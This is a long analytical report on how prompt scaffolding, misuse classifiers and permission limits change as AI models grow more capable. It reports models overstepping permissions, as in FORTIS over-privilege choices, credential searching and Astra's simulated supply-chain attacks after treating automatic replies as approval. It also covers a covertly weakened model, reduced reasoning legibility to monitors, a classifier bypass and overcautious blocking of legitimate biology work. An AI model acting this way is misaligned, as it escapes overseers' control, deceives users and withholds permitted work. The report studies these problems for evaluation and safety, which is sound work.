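The 80 per cent cut is larger than the 30 to 50 per cent that Jones predicted, but Anthropic didn't delete everything it took out of the prompt. It moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and kept instructions for using tools only in the descriptions of those tools. Anthropic doesn't say how much text it deleted and how much it moved. The 80 per cent is therefore an upper limit on what the models stopped needing, and only if nothing else grew.

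As evidence that the cut was safe, Anthropic reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The company ran these tests itself and gave no scores. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the tests mainly measure whether Claude completes well-defined programming tasks. The team is adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue.

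Anthropic wrote some of its original rules to avoid worst cases such as deleting files, which coding scores are a poor way to detect. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes files in 1 session out of 10,000. About 95 per cent of the time, a run of 500 test tasks would contain no such deletion. If removing a rule doubled the rate, the run would still contain none about 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic has not published a comparison of how often rare destructive actions occur with the long prompt and with the short one.

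This doesn't make the cut reckless, because Claude Code also has approval prompts and the auto mode classifier, which can stop a dangerous command whatever the system prompt contains. A company that makes a similar cut for an agent with full rights to its database and no such checks takes a much larger risk than Anthropic did.

### Shorter prompts at other companies and in independent tests

OpenAI's guide for developers, *Using GPT-5.6*, gives similar advice. It reports that in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent while reducing tokens by 41 to 66 per cent and cost by 33 to 67 per cent. OpenAI warns that these figures are only directional. It recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness.

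OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, written for the preceding model, explains that older prompts often describe the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help. It advises developers to reserve words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, including safety rules. Google's advice for Gemini 3, quoted in Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide*, is also to be concise, because the model may over-analyse elaborate prompts written for its predecessors.

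OpenAI's figures compare long and short prompts on coding agents but, like Rajasekaran's study, they don't compare the effect across generations of models. The shorter prompts might have worked better with the earlier models too, which would mean developers had always been making their prompts too long.

Independent tests of standing instruction files for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, make this a serious possibility. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents on real programming problems, with and without the files. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both kinds increased the cost and the number of steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing and running such agents, puts the extra cost at roughly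 20 per cent.

The agents generally followed the instructions, so they tested more and explored more of the code. This made them slower but not noticeably more successful. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a possible reason. In 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, the agents failed because they designed a feature badly or connected it wrongly. They rarely lacked project information that a context file could have supplied. In a further check, a project's real context file never turned a near miss into a success.

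Khatri's results rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, but not a smaller one that many companies would still care about. A file might also make the agent follow a company's conventions without helping it pass a test. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends keeping only specific instructions that the agent couldn't get from the code itself, which is close to Cherny's advice on such files.

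These studies provide little evidence about safety instructions, because the files seldom contain any. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an analysis of 2,303 files from 1,925 projects in which guidance on security was relatively rare. A developer can use this research to justify deleting a description of the project's folders, but not a line that tells the agent not to touch the payment records.

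### Instructions that new models need

Anthropic reports that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make Fable 5's work worse. But its guide to Fable 5 also has a long list of instructions to add. Most of what Anthropic wants removed covers how the model should do its work, while much of what it wants added covers when to stop and how to report what it has done.

One added instruction limits the model to what the user requested. Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or backing up the code, so Anthropic suggests telling it that when a user describes a problem or asks a question, it should report its findings and not fix anything until asked. In the billing example, an engineer who wants to know why customers were charged twice may not want the agent to start issuing refunds. An agent that could barely find the cause would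 be less likely to try issuing them.

Another added instruction is for the model to check every statement about its progress against a tool result. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, though the guide includes no numbers. The instruction matters more when an agent works for hours unattended, because its report may be the first thing the user sees.

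For long jobs, Anthropic also recommends verifiers, which are separate agents that start with an empty context window and compare the work with the specification. They tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. Rajasekaran had found the same with Opus 4.5, so this part of the scaffolding has remained useful through several releases. In early runs, though, Rajasekaran's evaluator found real faults and then approved the work anyway, and its judgements seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

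The problem that context resets once solved has returned in a milder form in Fable 5. In very long sessions, the model sometimes suggests starting a new session or cuts its work short, most often when the harness displays a countdown of the remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown or, if that isn't possible, telling the model that it has plenty of context left. A developer who removed the resets for Opus 4.5 was right to do so, but couldn't assume that later models would also work without them.

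Instructions left over from an older model can also cause problems with a newer one. For example, some developers tell a model to write out its reasoning in its answer. With Fable 5, this can trigger a classifier that protects the model's internal reasoning from being copied, and the request may then go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of the model the developer is paying for.

OpenAI's guides show that the instructions used to correct a model's behavior can reverse from one model to the next. OpenAI suggested prompting GPT-5.5 to run tests after making changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to test small changes more than necessary and supplies a prompt to restrain it. Astra is also more likely than its predecessors to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI offers wording that encourages it to carry on. But for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had stressed defining which actions require confirmation,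 including purchases and anything destructive, because that model could be very persistent.

Careless instructions do more harm when a model follows instructions more closely. OpenAI says that Astra is more sensitive to what it reads in skills and AGENTS.md files, and that an unclear or conflicting line may cause it to stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files. An older model might have ignored such a line, so a developer could have left it in place without noticing any harm.

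A model's general ability is a poor guide to which corrections it will need. Fable 5 delegates to other agents more readily than earlier Claude models, while Astra may delegate less than developers want. Google Cloud tells developers moving between Gemini versions that they can't easily predict how a new version will respond to their prompts without testing.

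## Safeguards against misuse and what they cost in usefulness

Unlike compensating scaffolding, misuse safeguards exist because of a model's strengths, so AI companies have mostly added to them as their models improved.

Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguard that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave the model only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure companies. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, the company has also strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity.

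Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the set partly because its models had become able to do real scientific work. For example, it asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A developer may therefore discover that a model needs a new safeguard only after training it.

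### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It released Fable 5 to the general public with a new set of classifiers, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted.

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

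Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

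The classifiers also blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms, laboratory results and ordinary biology lessons. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching without waiting gave programmers and financial analysts the model earlier, but left biologists with a worse version. The safeguard made the model less useful than Mythos 5, but Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without it.

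Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. If an attacker gets slightly past the classifier, the model helps only with something in the margin, such as routine defensive work, and still refuses to build an attack. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

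Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the classifier. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Several, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, but still trained a new classifier, which blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless programming and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

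Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but inventing the claim would have been risky because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with weaker models. If the comparison is right, the additional blocks prevented little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The main benefit of the blocks may have been to reassure the government.

### Restrictions hidden from users

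Fable 5 also had a restriction that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card but didn't notify users when their answers were weakened.

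Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but it provoked an immediate backlash. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

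Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison, it said it had hidden the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

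That tradeoff was worth making, because hidden restrictions make a model's failures impossible to interpret. Suppose an engineer deletes a line from a system prompt and tests Fable 5 on some code for training a language model. If the answer is poor, the engineer can't tell whether the cause is the missing line, a lack of ability or a hidden restriction. A researcher who compared models on such tasks would unknowingly publish misleading results.

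Howard's objection is harder to answer. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons protect the public, but limits on AI research also protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic said the restriction was meant to avoid accelerating those most willing to break its rules. That may have been its reason, but customers have more reason to be sceptical of a safeguard that also benefits the company imposing it.

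### GPT-6 Astra and the uneven cost of restrictions

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file.

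OpenAI at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access as soon as it can.

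Tests of an earlier model show how much such restrictions can limit its usefulness to the people they affect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent. The version available to defenders through Daybreak Blue answered 2 per cent, so joining that programme alone gave them almost no extra help with these requests.

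For most other work, the safeguards reduce usefulness only slightly. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked four points above Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability, even with the fallback switched on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares a later pair of models that again differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent.

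The loss of usefulness from the safeguards would look small if averaged over all users, but a security researcher who spends the whole day on blocked tasks loses nearly all the benefit the new model could offer.

Safeguards can also affect people outside the restricted fields. OpenAI warns that its checks may pause or stop legitimate work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks.

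### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The classifier isn't especially inaccurate. The problem is that there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many mistakes. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, still only about 2 per cent of its blocks would be right. Reducing the share of harmless requests that it blocks helps far more:

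| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number wrongly blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | about 500 | 95 | 16 per cent |

A classifier that is usually wrong when it blocks something can still be worth having. Suppose each false positive costs a user $2 in lost time and a worse answer. At the higher error rate, false positives cost $10,000 in total, so each of the 95 correct blocks must prevent an average of about $105 of harm. At the lower rate, each must prevent only about $10.50. Most harmful requests would not lead to an attack, but one break-in at a hospital could cost more than all the false positives.

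Small error rates add up over a session. If a filter has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each request, about 5 per cent of sessions with ten requests will contain at least one false positive. An agent that makes 200 requests during a job has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Lowering the error rate to 0.05 per cent reduces that chance to under 10 per cent. These figures assume that false positives occur independently, but in practice they would cluster in jobs that involve security or biology. They still suggest that a filter that is tolerable in a chat may become a serious obstacle when the same model works alone for hours.

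Attackers can also keep trying. If a classifier missed 5 per cent of attempts at random, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting through. Misses aren't random, though, and a developer that sees 13 blocked attempts from one account can suspend it. Red-team tests, in which people try to break the safeguard over many attempts, are therefore more informative than a catch rate on single requests.

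### Fewer blocks from the same safeguards

A classifier typically scores each request and blocks those that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but lets more harmful requests through. A classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce false positives without missing more attacks. Users then find the safeguard less intrusive, even though the developer hasn't removed anything.

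Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers trained from a constitution, a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They also required moderately more computing.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, monitors every exchange as the model writes. A second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, provides a check that takes more computing. The system refused 0.05 per cent of requests in actual use and added only 3.5 per cent as much computing as the previous generation did. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in even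 half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The two refusal figures aren't directly comparable, although they seem to show a more than sevenfold fall. The first is an increase measured over conversations, while the second is a share of individual requests and includes any harmful ones that the system was right to refuse.

The 0.05 per cent rate dates from January 2026. Five months later, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in up to 5 per cent of sessions, mainly because Anthropic had given them far more to block. A classifier that covers most of biology, along with offensive cybersecurity, is more likely to block harmless requests than one that only has to recognise questions about certain weapons. Better classifiers had reduced the usefulness lost to safeguards, but a more capable model then increased that loss again.

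Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In the company's own tests, its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. If the two cybersecurity reductions apply to similar users, about 16 per cent of the original cybersecurity blocks remain.

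Fable 5.2 has more precise safeguards than Fable 5, but its classifiers still block tasks such as testing a system by attacking it, writing exploits and most biology research. Because the model is also much more capable, a user could mistake this precision for a reduced need for guardrails. Anyone who forecasts "fewer guardrails" for the next release would have to state whether they mean that safeguards will be removed or made more precise.

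Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The fall in blocked requests can't confirm this, because a higher cut-off for blocking would have produced the same fall. The published reductions also don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of the blocked requests.

Developers can also make safeguards less intrusive by setting different restrictions for different users. Anthropic has verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for models with looser restrictions. If approved users make harmful requests much less often than the public, blocking their work prevents less harm. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Verification programmes depend on how well a company can judge its applicants, and they help established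 firms more than amateurs who find security flaws in their spare time.

Safeguards also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic requires business customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It is developing a system that would run this monitoring automatically on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so customers would no longer have to hand over the data.

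### Whether better models refuse harmful requests themselves

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are better at refusing harmful requests. In *SafeRBench*, they gave 1,128 such requests to 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and scored both the reasoning and the answers.

Safety mostly improved with size, but not steadily. The overall safety score of the DeepSeek-R1 models rose from 34 for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to 51 for the largest, with 671 billion. In the Qwen3 series, the score rose from 37 for the smallest model to 76 for one with 30 billion parameters, then fell to 54 for the largest, with 235 billion.

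The largest Qwen3 model explicitly refused only about 20 per cent of the requests, compared with about 70 per cent for the 30-billion-parameter model and 46 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so they would have missed answers that steered the user towards something safe without saying no. But they also rated the largest model's answers as more dangerous and easier to carry out than the 30-billion-parameter model's, so missed refusals can't explain the whole difference.

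They attribute the decline to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model recognises the risk but helps anyway. The series has only one such drop, so the cause could equally be how Qwen's developers trained that model. All 19 models are also old, and a larger model isn't the same as a newer one. Still, the results undermine the assumption that refusals improve automatically with ability.

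In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from an earlier generation. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness.

Astra let through 8.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 41 per cent for its predecessor, a nearly fivefold reduction. If the average request that Astra let through could do more than five times as much damage as before, the total risk would still be higher. OpenAI kept its other layers of protection, including its classifiers, and improved their detection of misuse spread across several conversations.

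### The limits of a perfect guard

Better engineering can make classifiers more accurate, but for some policies it can't make them perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, preprint, November 2026) proves a condition that determines when a perfect guard can exist.

A policy here is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a language model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it.

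If the algorithm exists, a developer can use it as the guard, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose a perfect guard exists and we want to check a particular text. Since the model can produce any text, a program can search through all prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that produces this one. It then gives the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict must be right. The search and the guard together form the algorithm, so the policy is decidable.

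A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, meaning that an algorithm can always check whether a text violates it. No algorithm can do the same for a rule against any program that would ever delete a payment record, if the rule covers all possible programs. The difficulty is the same as in the halting problem, which is undecidable because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

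If a policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts. If a guard misjudged only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections and get a perfect guard, which the theorem rules out. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts. Using a more capable language model as the guard doesn't help, because it is still a program.

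The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard will be wrong in practice. Infinitely many texts can still be a negligible share of what people request, and a guard that made one mistake in a billion requests would be consistent with the proof. Amer and colleagues make this point and also identify cases in which perfect enforcement is possible, such as outputs of limited length. Real models have such limits, but there are still too many possible texts to list.

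For a company that buys or builds a classifier, the paper's practical advice is more useful than the theorem. It says that rules defining forbidden outputs by their meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate for a particular kind of use and attacker. It also suggests controlling an agent's actions where exact enforcement matters. A program that can see and stop every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, even when no guard could have predicted them from the agent's code.

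### Are the safeguards excessive or futile?

The safeguards have led some users to look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but, like Cherny, thought its safeguards were triggered too easily.

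Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model refused to help people working on cancer and held back on the AI side of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic's account supports much of this. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model and was unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic also notes that useful research can closely resemble dangerous research, as when scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

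Amer and colleagues argue that blocking too much can make people less safe as well as less productive, because a refusal may withhold a warning or a remedy. In cybersecurity, a defender who can't find out how an attacker would exploit a flaw may fail to fix it. Mozilla, which had access to Mythos 5.2, reported that it scored roughly twice as high as its predecessor on measures of vulnerability discovery in the Firefox browser. A smaller software company without access would have to find flaws in its own products by other means.

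These are good reasons to make classifiers more exact and to verify more defenders, but weaker reasons to remove the classifiers for everyone, since attackers would get the same answers. A false positive in biology usually means a researcher gets a worse answer, while Anthropic thinks misuse could be catastrophic. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is, so people can reasonably disagree about how many harmless requests to block. But Anthropic could hardly have justified blocking questions about laboratory results for long, because answering them gives an attacker almost no help.

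Others consider the safeguards futile because attackers will either find a jailbreak or use another model. Sufficiently determined attackers will find a jailbreak, as Anthropic more or less concedes. But if each attack on Fable 5 requires weeks of expert work and Anthropic blocks the technique once it finds out, far fewer people will succeed than if they could simply ask.

The argument about other models is stronger, and Anthropic's response to the Amazon report partly relies on it. When every model can write the same demonstration, blocking it in one of them prevents little harm. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this in its first criterion, which is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, including weaker AI models. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people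 can discover it.

By the same reasoning, a misuse safeguard can become unnecessary when other models catch up. If a freely available model can give the same help next year, blocking that help in Fable 5 will only inconvenience its honest users. Developers should therefore regularly review old restrictions against what attackers can get elsewhere. Such a review is least useful for a new model that is ahead of all others in cybersecurity or biology, because attackers can't yet get the same help elsewhere.

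## Whether more capable models stay within their permissions

Misuse safeguards deal with people who ask a model for something harmful. An agent can also do harm during an ordinary request if it goes beyond what anyone authorised. Permission limits guard against this, so whether more capable models need fewer of them depends partly on whether those models are less likely to overstep.

A model can become better at a task without becoming more likely to stay within its permissions. Suppose the engineer asks the agent why the billing program charged some customers twice, and the agent doesn't have access to one of the tables it tries to read. The old model reports the problem and stops, while the new model finds another way to open the table and explains the double charges correctly. The new model does better on a test that scores only the explanation, even though nobody agreed to let it read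 the table, which might also contain staff salaries.

### How often models choose more access than they need

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose more access than a request requires, which the researchers call over-privilege. They created three simulated settings for email, online retail and computer files. Each setting has 56 to 62 tools and 20 skills, with written limits on what each skill allows. They ranked the skills and tools on five levels, from looking up basic information (level 0) to bulk changes and administration (level 4), but didn't show the models the ranking.

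A model could often meet a request with tools at several levels. To find out how many emails are unread, for example, it could use a level 0 tool that counts the messages in one folder, or a level 4 tool that summarises the whole mailbox. The broader tool is easier to use because it requires no inputs, while the level 0 tool requires the folder name and the account.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, which has 600 requests, the model reads short descriptions of the 20 skills and picks one. Its choice is over-privileged if a lower-level skill would have been enough. In the second, which has 1,543 requests, the model is assigned the right skill and gets the skill's full document, including its limits, along with every tool in that setting. The model then lists the tools it would use. Its choice is over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest low-level set that would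 be enough for the request.

Li and colleagues tested ten models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-Max. Their fail rate counts both over-privileged choices and empty or unreadable answers. When choosing skills, Claude Opus 4.7 failed least often, on 35.5 per cent of requests, and GPT-5.4 failed most often, on 52.7 per cent. With tools, the rates ranged from 45.2 per cent for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6 per cent for GPT-5.4.

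The failures depended heavily on how clear the request was:

| Task | Kind of request | Fail rates of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | Clear about the access needed | 3–17% |
| Choosing a skill | Wording suggests full control | 18–41% |
| Choosing a skill | Verb has several meanings | 33–62% |
| Choosing a skill | Wording suggests a broader scope than needed | 75–87% |
| Choosing tools | Clear about the access needed | 5–51% |
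| Choosing tools | Mentions several targets | 12–68% |
| Choosing tools | Close to the limit of the assigned skill | 71–96% |
| Choosing tools | A broader tool is more convenient | 75–98% |

None of these requests was an attack. In one request near a skill's limit, the user wanted to send an email marked as high priority. The assigned skill had no tool for setting the priority, so the model chose a level 4 tool that could. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, and that something outside the model has to enforce those limits.

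Li and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models from the same company and found that size didn't consistently help. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini on all eight kinds of request. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash when a broader tool was more convenient, but worse on clear requests for tools, failing 22.5 per cent of the time compared with Flash's 4.5 per cent. But Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on all eight. They argue that developers can't simply wait for the next generation of models to fix the problem.

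Empty answers distort some of these comparisons. GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer to 23 per cent of the tool requests, while GPT-5.4-mini almost always answered. Among usable answers, the two models chose over-privileged tools about equally often, at 57 and 59 per cent. GPT-5.4 was still worse at choosing skills.

The study includes only one pair of successive full-size models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and their fail rates for choosing skills were nearly identical. But many of GPT-5.5's failures were empty answers. Among usable answers, the share of over-privileged skill choices fell from 53 per cent to about 38 per cent, while the share for tools stayed at 56 to 57 per cent. This mixed result supports the finding that progress is inconsistent, but it is less discouraging than the fail rates alone.

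### What the benchmark can't show about products

A company can't use these rates to predict how often an agent will exceed its permissions in a real product. The models only named the skills and tools they would use and never ran them. The researchers wrote the requests so that a broader option was always available, and they deliberately left out any instruction to use as little access as possible. A real product can include that instruction, give the agent fewer tools and ask the user before the agent sends or deletes anything.

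Some over-privileged choices would also be harmless. Someone who wants to know how many emails are unread would hardly object to a summary of the mailbox, even though that choice counts as level 4. Deleting a whole folder is much worse, but it adds the same amount to the fail rate.

Comparisons between the ten models are more useful than the rates themselves, because all ten faced the same requests. The models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so evidence on the newest models has to come from other sources.

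### OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or got around an action that a reviewing model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
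| Attacked a planted target outside its assignment during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI created the tests on warnings and blocked actions after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the right answers to them. During training, OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the results suggest that the effect carried over to new situations.

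The instructions on when to ask the user more than halved Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions in the office tests but reduced Astra's by only about an eighth. This fits the prediction that better models need fewer instructions. However, Astra's rate was still 4.3 per cent with the instructions. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but a company that finds out through live use risks losing money.

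OpenAI also gave both models 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex and had another model simulate the tools. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a difference too large to be due to chance.

However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to other systems. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to set up a recurring agent to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave that agent broader permissions than the job required without asking first. This is much like the over-privilege in FORTIS, except that Astra was acting on a real task from OpenAI's records.

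The fall in flags may also overstate the improvement. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so test awareness that appears in the written reasoning can't explain the result.

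### The AI Security Institute's opposite result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI gave the models difficult security tasks in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and recorded whether they attacked software projects outside the task. These were supply chain attacks, which target software that other people build into their own products.

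Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The attacks were simulated, so nobody was harmed, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that are supposed to block them.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability. A weaker model can look more restrained than it is because its failed attempts don't count as completed attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at a set of long cybersecurity scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. That is roughly a twofold increase, while completed attacks in AISI's test rose almost fivefold, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. A completed attack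 does the same harm to a software project whether the agent is less restrained than its predecessor or just more competent.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is an improvement, but it provides no protection if the agent treats any reply as approval.

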